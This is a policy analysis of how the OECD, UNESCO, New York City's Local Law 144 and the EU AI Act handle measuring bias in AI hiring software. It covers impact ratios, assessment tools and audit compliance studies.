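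This is a weak argument against a metric for software that selects people. An auditor uses the same method to count the men and women who pass, whether a written exam, a table of points or a neural network assessed them. The four-fifths rule dates from 1978, long before employers used machine learning. The argument is much stronger for language models, whose benchmarks can become outdated within a few years.

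Even then, governments could have put the details in an annex for a committee to update. The OECD Council did something similar when it told the digital policy committee to "develop and iterate" practical guidance, but did not tell it to include a test for bias.

The OECD's preference for flexibility also makes measurement more important. Under recommendation 2.3(a), governments should adopt "outcome-based approaches", which set a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. A regulator who wanted less bias would need a way to measure it to tell whether a company had achieved that result.

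### One text for every sector

Both texts cover software that recommends songs as well as software that helps judges, so a single bias threshold would have been too strict for some uses and too lenient for others. Equal selection rates, for example, would make no sense for breast cancer screening. UNESCO's paragraph 11 calls for "a contextual assessment" when principles conflict. In September 2020 the experts had written more directly of "inevitable trade-offs", which became "may be tensions" in the adopted text.

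*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022), a paper about the EU's AI Act, describes standardisation versus localisation as one of three axes of disagreement about AI fairness. Standard tests make it easier to compare companies, while local ones can take account of a particular workplace or community. Governments could have combined the two by choosing a separate test for each sector. UNESCO's members named employment, welfare and health care as sensitive uses in paragraph 62, and could have started with a test for hiring alone.

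Because sectors vary, no single test for bias would suit them all, but each sector could have its own. A procedure in which organisations explain their choice of measure would also work across sectors. A hospital could explain why it compares missed diagnoses, and an employer could explain why it compares selection rates.

### Capacity and cost

Some governments have experienced labour inspectors and data protection authorities, while others have few people who could check an AI system. UNESCO's members acknowledged in paragraph 49 that states would be "at different stages of readiness". The same paragraph led to one of the few recorded disputes about a method. In September 2020 the experts wanted UNESCO to help develop "a globally accepted methodology" for ethical impact assessment. The adopted text instead provides for "a UNESCO methodology" and support for "interested" states. Russia still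 objected that the monitoring provisions overemphasised evaluation, which it said was not UNESCO's job, and that such an extensive section was premature. Many other states disagreed with Russia.

Cost to companies was also a concern. The OECD asks governments to pay special attention to small and medium-sized enterprises, and all three versions of UNESCO's text include a warning against burdening small companies with certification. In its 2019 book the OECD notes that human rights have "a reputation as being costly to business" in some contexts, and that approaches based on ethics or responsible business conduct therefore "seem promising". This suggests that some people at the OECD thought companies would accept general principles more easily, but it isn't evidence that companies blocked a test for bias.

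Capacity and cost don't explain why governments preferred impact assessments to metrics, though they are good reasons to give small employers more time or simpler duties. The OECD calls human rights impact assessments "resource-intensive", while an employer that already records applicants' sex can calculate two selection rates in minutes. Other metrics, such as the true positive rate, would take more work.

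### Leaving the details to standards bodies

Governments often agree on a goal and leave the technical details to organisations such as ISO. Both texts call for international standards, so this reason is well documented. It doesn't fully explain the missing method, however, because the governments did not ask for a standard on measuring bias. UNESCO's members asked for measurable levels of safety and transparency only.

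The drafts suggest that fairness may never have been added to the call for international standards because that call began as a provision on safety. In May 2020 the experts put it in the principle on safety and security. By September they had moved it to the policy area on governance, added transparency, and introduced the phrase "measurable, testable levels", which the governments kept.

Standards bodies would have been poorly suited to settling the whole question. Engineers can define an impact ratio precisely, but whether 0.8 is fair enough is a political choice. Governments could have made that choice themselves, or asked a standards body to define several metrics and let each country choose among them. They could also have asked for a standard form for publishing results, which would have supported the procedure without settling which metric is best.

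### What the procedure would have required

Under such a procedure, the logistics company might publish a one-page statement reporting selection rates of 60% for men and 20% for women, and an impact ratio of 0.33, which is below its chosen threshold of 0.8. The company would then have to explain why the job justified the gap or what it planned to change. If it had compared only the errors in its strength estimates, the trade union could see that selection rates were missing and ask for them.

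The company could still choose a flattering metric or a very low threshold, and an independent auditor would need to check its figures. A small employer that published results for three or four applicants could also reveal who they were. Governments could have exempted employers with few applicants or let them combine several years of results.

UNESCO's paragraph 39 comes close to this procedure but leaves disclosure of fairness measures optional. The rapporteur's report mentions no proposal to require it, so there is no way to know whether governments would have accepted one.

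## The assessment tools that the OECD and UNESCO issued later

UNESCO and the OECD have since published tools for putting their recommendations into practice. In 2023 UNESCO published two questionnaires, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* about a single AI system and the *Readiness Assessment Methodology* about a country. The OECD runs an online catalogue of tools and metrics, and a reporting framework for companies that build advanced AI. In February 2026 it published guidance on due diligence for companies.

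Of the later tools, only the Ethical Impact Assessment and the due diligence guidance set out a full procedure for examining a system. The table shows which of the seven components of a bias audit they add.

| Component | Ethical Impact Assessment | Due diligence guidance |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | Yes: purpose, sector, users, stage of the project | Partly: a register of systems, examples of high-risk uses |
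| Groups | Partly: thirteen characteristics, and combinations of them | No |
| Metric | Left to the team | Left to the company |
| Threshold | Left to the team | Left to the company |
| Data and access | Partly: questions about training data, code and records | Partly: advice on what to document and disclose |
| Independence | Partly: questions about auditors and conflicts of interest | Partly: suggests outside reviews |
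| Consequences | Partly: the team names cases for stopping the system | Partly: stop the harm and remedy it |

### UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO wrote the assessment mainly for officials who buy AI systems for governments, because many algorithms enter sensitive public services through procurement. Companies can use it too. UNESCO suggests sending parts of the questionnaire to bidders, considering their answers when choosing a supplier, and writing requirements into the contract. Contract requirements could give the Recommendation some force that it lacks as soft law, since courts can enforce them.

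In the first part of the assessment, the team describes the system, explains why the project needs AI, states who is responsible, and plans how to consult the people affected. The team must also establish that nobody will use the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out.

The second part has seven sections, which together cover the principles in the Recommendation. Each section begins with questions about safeguards and ends with two tables, where the team lists and rates the benefits and harms it expects. UNESCO wants the team to start during the design phase and return to the form regularly once the system is in use.

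Section 6 covers fairness, non-discrimination and diversity. UNESCO asks whether anyone has tested the algorithm with different groups and lists thirteen characteristics to consider, including race, gender, age, language and disability. The team should also specify whether the tests covered groups that combine several of these characteristics. The Recommendation does not mention such combinations.

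Sexual orientation is not among the thirteen items on UNESCO's list for testing software, and governments had dropped it from the fairness principle during the negotiations. UNESCO does include it in an earlier question about the diversity of the project team. A team that followed both lists would therefore consider sexual orientation when choosing its members but might not when testing its software, although UNESCO says the testing list is not exhaustive.

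In question 6.2.1.1.1, UNESCO asks whether there was a difference between groups in the accuracy rate "or any other performance metric used". It then asks whether there was "a discriminatory effect for particular groups". UNESCO does not explain how to use the first answer to reach the second, or how large a difference must be to count as discriminatory.

The questions about data have a similar problem. UNESCO asks whether the data is "well-balanced" and reflects the diversity of the "targeted end-user population", as if these were one property. When one group is a small minority, a dataset can't be both balanced and representative. It's also unclear who the end users of hiring software are. In the annex, UNESCO gives hospital patients as an example of end users, which suggests that job applicants would count, but a supplier might reasonably take the term to mean the recruiters who operate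 the software.

Fairness metrics appear in question 6.2.3.2, under the accessibility heading. UNESCO asks how the team has approached fairness "from a technical perspective" and whether it can name the notion of fairness "that the AI system is calibrated for". The examples are individual fairness (treating similar people similarly), demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). A footnote refers to a 2019 article for more detail. UNESCO thus knew of several notions of fairness and left the choice to the team.

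In practice the supplier may choose the notion of fairness. UNESCO gives the example of a team that is buying a system, does not own the data and does not yet know exactly what the system will look like. Such a team can fill in the project description, the proportionality check and part of the governance section. It can pass most other sections, including the one on fairness, to the bidders or leave them until it has chosen a supplier. If bidders fill in the fairness section, they would be answering questions about bias in their own products while competing for the contract, and could name whichever notion of fairness their products satisfy.

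### Two answers for the same hiring tool

Suppose a public employment agency wants to buy the hiring tool that selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B but selects 80% of the qualified applicants from each group. Two officials fill in the form independently, using the same figures.

| Question | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Notion of fairness (6.2.3.2) | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
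| Difference between groups (6.2.1.1.1) | None: true positive rate of 80% in both | Yes: selection rates of 50% and 20% |
| Discriminatory effect (6.2.1.1.2) | No | Yes, on group B |
| Gravity of the harm (6.3.2) | Moderate or minor | Serious |
| Likelihood of the harm (6.3.2) | Low | Very high |

Both officials read the form and did the arithmetic correctly. A third official might report accuracy, the only metric UNESCO names in the question, and conclude that the tool works better for group B.

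The annex explains how to rate harms but does not resolve the disagreement. It describes four levels of gravity in words, from "moderate/minor" to "catastrophic". A serious harm leads to a "temporary degradation" of human dignity, autonomy or integrity, among other things, and a critical one to a degradation that is "significant and enduring". An official could argue for either rating, depending on how long a rejected applicant stays out of work. The four levels of likelihood are also described in words, with "high" meaning that the harm is probable. UNESCO acknowledges that severity is relative and depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". The annex contains no percentages, so an official could not look up whether a gap of 30 percentage points is acceptable.

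A team could, however, write down a threshold in one place. For each harm, UNESCO asks the team to list the extreme cases that would justify stopping the system immediately and the cases that would require an investigation, with a time limit for fixing the problem. As a reason to stop, the first official could enter "proof of intentional discrimination", which the agency would probably never find. The second could enter "an impact ratio below 0.8", in which case the agency could not use this tool, whose ratio is 0.40.

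In section 10 of the assessment, UNESCO also asks the team whether an audit process exists, who oversees it, whether the auditors are internal or external, how often they work, and whether anyone has checked them for conflicts of interest. These are good questions about independence, but the team doesn't have to state the auditors' criteria. It could describe a yearly external audit in detail without revealing whether the auditors look at selection rates.

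As an audit, then, the form fails ISO's test that auditors who work separately should reach similar conclusions. It works better as a disclosure procedure, because a team that answers it fully will have named the groups it compared, its notion of fairness, the differences it found and the results that would make it stop. If the two officials worked for different cities and both cities published their forms, a trade union could see that they had measured different things and ask why. But UNESCO only encourages governments to publish, and a team can leave the notion of fairness blank without failing.

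### The pilots in Latin America

UNESCO tested the assessment in Latin America with GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, describes the pilots in a case study it produced with help from AI. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. In Peru, five public bodies assessed systems used in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. In Paraguay, the private company Excelsis assessed a chatbot that it uses with company data.

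Participants said the assessment made them examine parts of their work for the first time, and several called the experience transformative. In Bogotá it raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether its supervision of Chatico was sufficient. In Paraguay it exposed gaps between the assessment and national regulation. The teams asked for an interactive online version, plainer language, more environmental and social indicators, and modules that would let an institution focus on what matters most for its system. UNESCO says it is already using these suggestions to revise the assessment.

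The case study reports no measured difference between groups, perhaps because none of the systems it describes was hiring software. But a chatbot can also be biased, and Bogotá could have checked whether Chatico answered older residents' questions as well as younger residents'. The format also makes measurement unlikely. Teams typically complete the assessment in one or two sessions of about half a day, which is enough time to discuss a system but not to test it. They can answer the question about accuracy with figures only if someone brings those figures to the meeting.

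The pilots are therefore reasonable evidence that the assessment starts useful conversations, but weak evidence that it reduces bias. This is because they rely on participants' accounts of the experience, and Apolitical notes that the published record does not detail what the institutions changed afterwards.

The *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024), a plan for Latin America and the Caribbean, provides for annual reports on how countries are using both of UNESCO's tools, which may supply more evidence. It also provides for a method for designing AI regulation and supervising compliance, which UNESCO and the development bank CAF would help countries apply.

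Getting information is often the first obstacle for anyone outside government. Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini write in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* that states are failing to meet their existing duties to disclose how they use AI, and that some people do not even know that software influenced a decision about them. They produced their tool for a network of civil society and academic organisations that UNESCO facilitates. The network's members compared 27 existing initiatives, such as public registers of algorithms, and then developed a template that officials can use to publish information and that journalists or citizens can use to request it. Nayyar and colleagues suggest combining it with the Ethical Impact Assessment. Using the two together could help an auditor obtain records, but the auditor would still have to choose a metric.

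### The Readiness Assessment Methodology

The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines countries. UNESCO promised it in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation to help governments find out how prepared they are to carry the Recommendation out. It covers five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. An independent consultant or research organisation gathers the answers, with support from a national team that includes officials, academics, companies and civil society. The result is a report on the country and a plan for improving its laws and institutions. UNESCO says the aim is not to rank countries.

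Chile, for example, has completed the assessment. UNESCO worked there for a year with the government and a consultancy, and supplemented the results by consulting more than 300 experts, civil society representatives and members of the public.

The questions include whether a country has a national AI strategy, whether the strategy has a budget, and whether it requires an impact assessment before organisations use AI in certain fields. The answers could help explain why nobody in a country audits hiring software, for instance because no authority has the power or the staff to do so. But like the OECD's report on its Adherents, they don't show how a particular system treats people.

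### The OECD's catalogue

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* is a public website to which anyone can submit a tool or a formula. *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the OECD's page for contributors, defines a tool broadly, with examples that range from software that checks for bias to teaching material. An entry has a short description and may include examples of use. Anyone who submits a metric must supply at least one link or reference, such as a website or a code repository.

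The OECD Secretariat vets submissions to the catalogue "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", and entries are reviewed twice a year. But a disclaimer below the entries states that the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Most plausibly, the staff check whether an entry describes a tool correctly, but not whether the tool works. A company that chose a bias test from the catalogue could not claim that the OECD had approved the test.

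Demographic disparity, one of the fairness metrics in the catalogue, compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones. In the OECD's worked example, men make up 54% of rejected and 68% of accepted applicants, so there is no disparity against them. If all other applicants are women, they make up 46% of the rejected and 32% of the accepted, which is a disparity against women.

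For the hiring tool, group B accounts for 800 of the 1,300 rejections, or 62%, and 200 of the 700 acceptances, or 29%, so the metric shows a disparity. But it would also show one if the tool accepted 500 of 1,000 people from group A and 499 of 1,000 from group B. With two groups, the one with the lower selection rate always makes up a larger share of the rejected than of the accepted, however small the difference in rates. An auditor who treated every disparity as a failure would fail nearly every system, so the metric needs a threshold to be useful.

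Another entry, the OECD's *Fairness Compass*, covers the choice between metrics. According to its description, fairness has no universal definition, many notions of it conflict, and "choosing the right fairness objective is essential". The Compass is meant to make that choice transparent. The aim is sensible, but the OECD presents the Compass as one option among many and does not tell companies to use it.

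Other entries describe whole methods. The OECD's entry on the *Assessment framework for non-discriminatory AI systems* describes a questionnaire that a Finnish think tank and two universities developed for the Finnish government in 2022. Officials answer questions about a system's design, development and use, and receive a score for the risk of discrimination. The developers encourage officials to adapt the questions to their case, which makes the questionnaire more relevant but the scores harder to compare. The entry gives no examples of the questionnaire in use.

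Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, announced that the OECD had accepted its bias audits into the catalogue. Those audits take their method from New York City's law on hiring software, not from the OECD's principles. The catalogue helps people find methods like this one, but it also lets an employer whose software fails one test look for another that the software passes.

### Reporting under the G7 Hiroshima code

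In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should assess risks that include harmful bias and discrimination. The OECD manages a framework for developers to report publicly on what they do. *Projects*, a web page by a contributor to the OECD's AI work, lists a second version of the framework and describes it as a voluntary way to report on governance and risk management.

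Such reports can improve an auditor's access to information, particularly about language models, whose developers hold most of the relevant evidence. But they cover practices rather than results, so a developer can truthfully state that it tests its models for bias without publishing a score or saying which score would have stopped a release.

The OECD is willing to discuss thresholds for other risks. According to the same web page, it organised a public consultation on risk thresholds for the most advanced AI, and an expert panel on the same subject with the UK AI Safety Institute.

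### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The most detailed of these tools is the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), which two OECD committees approved on 26 January 2026. It explains how companies can follow both the OECD's AI Principles and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of voluntary standards on subjects such as human rights, labour and the environment. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 other governments and the European Union back the Guidance.

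The Guidance is for three groups of companies: those that supply inputs for AI, such as data, money or computing power; those that develop and operate AI systems; and those that use AI in their business. In the warehouse example, the software's developer belongs to the second group and the logistics company to the third. Both would go through six steps.

Step 1 is to adopt policies and assign responsibilities. The OECD suggests that companies "set risk-tolerance thresholds" to separate low, medium and high risks. This is the closest the Guidance comes to a threshold for bias, and the company picks the value. The logistics company could classify any impact ratio below 0.8 as a high risk, or only those below 0.3. With the second threshold, its own ratio of 0.33 would not be a high risk.

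In step 2, companies identify and assess harms. The OECD lists examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, including software that sorts job applicants' CVs, so the logistics company would have good reason to examine its software closely. The company should then work out whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a business partner. If it cannot address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe and most likely. Severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. One of the OECD's examples is a biased government system whose recommendations led to thousands of families losing their welfare payments.

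Step 2 also contains the OECD's most useful advice on measurement. Developers should try to ensure that the metrics they use to measure risk have been tested and have "proven, quantifiable utility". This would help with bias benchmarks for language models, but less with the hiring tool, where the difficulty is choosing a metric rather than calculating it reliably.

Step 3 is to stop, prevent or reduce harms. Developers should check whether their data is representative, monitor performance "against agreed metrics", and document the limitations and biases of their models. The OECD does not say who should agree on the metrics. Companies that use AI in their products and services could run independent tests where this is technically feasible. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This is realistic for a large company with hundreds of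 systems, but it also means that the logistics company could raise its impact ratio from 0.33 to 0.40 and say it was following the Guidance.

Under step 4, companies track whether their measures work, for instance by recording test sets and metrics and by commissioning internal or outside reviews. Step 5 is to publish the results, including the significant risks they found, how they ranked and addressed them, and details of their evaluations. A company that did all this would give a trade union much of the information it needs to judge the company, although the OECD allows for commercial confidentiality.

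Under Step 6, which covers remedies, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to put the affected people in the position they would have been in without it. Remedies include compensation, an apology and a change of policy. The OECD mentions "algorithmic audits by independent, multidisciplinary panels" as one way to support a remedy. Unlike UNESCO's paragraph 29, Step 6 specifies who should provide the remedy. If the logistics company chose a 40-kilogram requirement that the work did not justify, it caused the harm and should compensate the women it rejected. If the developer's software underestimated women's strength, the developer probably contributed and should share the cost.

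None of the six steps includes a metric or a threshold for bias. For each step, the OECD provides a table of related provisions in other frameworks, such as the EU's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk management framework. In the table for step 2, one entry for British government guidance reads "5.6: Bias audit". A reader who wants a method has to follow that reference, and the OECD does not say whether the British approach is good.

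### The dispute over a "risk-agnostic" approach

The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says this will keep the Guidance from going out of date. Each company is supposed to identify its own most important risks. OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that had lobbied for stronger wording for two years, was disappointed with this approach and objects that the Guidance does not list the many harms AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment, or illustrate them in detail. It also criticises the OECD for not drawing attention to governments as users, and potential misusers, of AI.

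OECD Watch still considers the Guidance useful. It approves of the six steps, the wide range of companies covered, and the emphasis on consulting affected people at every stage. It says the Guidance covers aspects that many similar laws and standards miss, and recommends that campaigners cite it in complaints and policy debates.

The OECD makes its case mainly to businesses. Companies face a growing number of frameworks that define risk management differently, and the tables of related provisions show them how one set of actions can satisfy several. The OECD also argues that responsible companies gain the trust of investors, customers and regulators, and avoid the cost of rebuilding their systems for each new market. It claims that the standards on which it based the Guidance provide "comprehensive coverage of all risk areas".

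The two positions are closer than they seem, because a document can cover every risk in general terms without explaining any of them. On bias, OECD Watch has the better argument. Unequal selection rates will remain a problem for some time, so the OECD could safely have added a worked example about hiring. A longer list of harms would not have been enough. If the OECD had added "discrimination in hiring" to such a list, the logistics company would know what to look for but not how large a gap in selection rates is too large.

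The examples that the OECD plans to publish online may provide a remedy. When it presented the Guidance, the OECD announced a navigation tool for later in 2026, with updates on new frameworks and use cases. OECD Watch expects the use cases to apply the Guidance to specific risks and types of company, and intends to press for the most serious ones. A use case about hiring software could recommend a metric without any change to the Guidance.

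### Complaints to National Contact Points

Companies that ignore the Guidance face no fine, but people can complain about them to a National Contact Point, an office that also promotes the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Although the Guidelines are voluntary for companies, each government that has signed up to them is bound to set up such an office.

Any person or organisation can file a complaint, which the OECD calls a "specific instance", about a company's conduct anywhere in the world. The complaint goes to the office in a country where the company operates or is based. The office offers mediation or a similar procedure, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. At the end, the office must publish a statement and may make recommendations, but it can't order a company to pay compensation or switch off its software.

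If the logistics company belonged to a multinational group, the trade union could use this route. It might argue that the company had never compared results for men and women, even though the OECD lists recruitment software among high-risk uses. This would be a strong complaint, because a contact point can establish whether a company carried out due diligence without deciding what fairness means. A complaint that a 20% selection rate for women is too low would be much harder to decide. The OECD says the Guidance can inform contact points' decisions, but it contains no standard they could apply to this question.

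One advantage of mediation here is that the parties can agree on their own test. The union and the company might settle on a minimum impact ratio, a yearly check by an outside statistician and a date for lowering the lifting requirement. That would supply the missing metric and threshold for one company. Another company using the same software could reach a different settlement or refuse to take part.

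## Laws and technical standards that do prescribe a measurement

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have some hiring software tested for bias with a fixed formula, and to publish the results. The European Union's AI Act lets developers choose their own measures, and several technical standards give guidance on choosing them. None of these texts sets a general limit on how unequal the results may be.

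### How New York City got a formula

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests software for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity. The city council left out a formula for calculating disparate impact, much as governments did at the OECD and UNESCO, but a city agency had the power to write one. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, published two drafts of a rule and held two public hearings before adopting a formula in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) in April 2023, after 17 months.

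The law covers software that helps employers screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The rule limits this to software for which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. A points table that a manager wrote by hand is therefore outside the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that this is true even if the manager deliberately chose discriminatory weights.

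The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. This means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a company gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and an interview and work history 30% each. It would not apply if the company gave the score and the interview 35% each, even with the same software and scores.

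The law also does not require an audit of software that employers use earlier in hiring to search a collection of CVs or invite people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position and employees under consideration for promotion.

### The groups and the two impact ratios

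The auditor must compare the sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two, but does not have to examine age, disability or religion.

If the software selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it gives scores, the auditor first calculates a scoring rate:

*scoring rate* = members of the group who score above the median of all applicants / all members of the group

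The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. Auditors can use this formula without knowing which score an employer requires, but it can hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 45/55, or 0.82. The company interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 160 men and 40 women. Women's selection rate is 4% and men's is 16%, a ratio of 0.25, but the auditor would only be required to publish the 0.82.

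An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but not all. In the department's example of software that scores "culture fit", one category has only 4 of the 168 applicants (2.4%), so the auditor has to include it. If one of those four people had scored differently, the group's rate would have moved by 25 percentage points.

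### Data, auditors and publication

The data must normally come from real use of the software. Several employers may pool their data, and an employer with too little data may use test data. Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or ethnicity from names or other clues, and must report how many applicants they could not assign to a group. The department has not specified how much data is enough or how to produce test data.

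An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the software. During the audit, they cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a substantial financial interest in either. But the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement in the middle of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

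The employer must repeat the audit every year and post a summary in the jobs section of its website before using the software. The summary includes the number of applicants, the rates and the impact ratio for each category. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. The notice explains how to request another selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to "opt out", but the rule does not require the employer to offer an alternative.

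### No passing mark

The hiring tool described earlier selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. If these were two of the city's ethnic categories, the employer would have to publish both rates and the impact ratio of 0.40, and could then keep using the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law does not require employers to act on an audit's findings.

Other discrimination laws still apply, and rejected applicants from group B could use the published ratio as evidence in a claim. The prescribed calculations are only a minimum, so the auditor could also report that the tool selects 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. But the employer does not have to explain the gap, and readers of the summary might never learn whether the rejected applicants could do the job.

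In the "culture fit" example, Asian women have the lowest impact ratio, 0.33, which is the same as the ratio for women in the warehouse example. The department does not mark that ratio as a failure or comment on it.

In ISO's terms this is not a complete audit, because the auditor does not decide whether the software passes or fails. It is closer to the disclosure procedure that governments could have put into the OECD and UNESCO texts. It differs from that procedure because New York set the groups and the metric but left out the duty to name a threshold and explain the result.

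### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as if they were looking for a job. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers, mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites.

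The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could have missed notices that employers sent by email. Most jobs in the sample were professional, so the results may differ for warehouses or shops.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might use it in a way the law does not cover, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

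Employers' discretion also distorts the results that the public sees. Suppose 100 employers use covered software, and 40 of them have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 12 of the other 60 and one of the 40 publish their audits, then 12 of the 13 published audits (92%) show a ratio of at least 0.8, although only 60% of the employers have one that high.

Some employers may have withheld audits with unfavorable results. Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386. But Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, and several auditors among them said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some auditors thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. One employer in the Cornell study had taken down a report that showed low ratios in two categories. It did not reply when the researchers asked why,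 and it may simply have stopped using the software in the city.

An employer with bad results has a reason to keep them private, because a lawsuit that uses the published ratio as evidence could cost more than the fines for violations. Those fines are up to 500 dollars at first and up to 1,500 dollars a day after that, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most 547,500 dollars a year. Applicants can still sue, even though federal agencies have given disparate impact low priority since 2025.

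### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. In the Cornell study, Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios instead, and nine out of 386 (2.3%) were below 0.8. These results are closer than they look because a full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. The comparison is rough because ratios within an audit are not independent. None of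 the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women alone.

Auditors applied even a simple formula inconsistently. The rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so an impact ratio cannot exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mainly because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rule also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

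Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and in at least one case the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores were worthless as evidence, because random scores will usually give similar results for every large group, however the software treats real applicants. Holistic AI, whose audits the OECD accepted into its catalogue, was one of the two most common auditors, with 20% of the reports. Wright and colleagues found that one of its audits, for the property company Lendlease, contained no impact ratios by race or ethnicity.

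Another problem is that pooling data can hide disparities. Suppose one company's software selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.5. Another company uses the same software for a different job and selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. In the pooled data, the software selects 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1, and both companies can publish it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because the worked example in it seems to merge the data from all jobs and employers. The paper recommends measuring impact for each position, as existing employment standards do.

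Many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing answers could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the software selected *s*, and *x* further applicants did not state their group, then the group's selection rate must be between these limits:

*s*/(*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*)

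In the hiring example, suppose 300 more people applied without stating their group. If they all belonged to group B and the software rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 200/1,300, or 15%. If they all belonged to group B and the software selected them all, the rate would be 500/1,300, or 38%. Compared with a rate of 50% for group A, the impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.77.

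Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would be 28%. Either way, a published ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence that the true ratio is above 0.8.

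### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

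The department relied on complaints, but the Comptroller's staff found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if they cannot tell that software assessed them. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law.

This may change, as the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department is also pursuing hidden fees, personalised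 prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

Inspectors with access to companies' internal information would help with null compliance, because they could establish whether an employer without an audit uses software covered by Local Law 144. The law would still not let them make an employer improve an impact ratio of 0.40.

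### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and it places most of the duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. New York could not easily place these duties on developers, because many of them are outside the city's jurisdiction.

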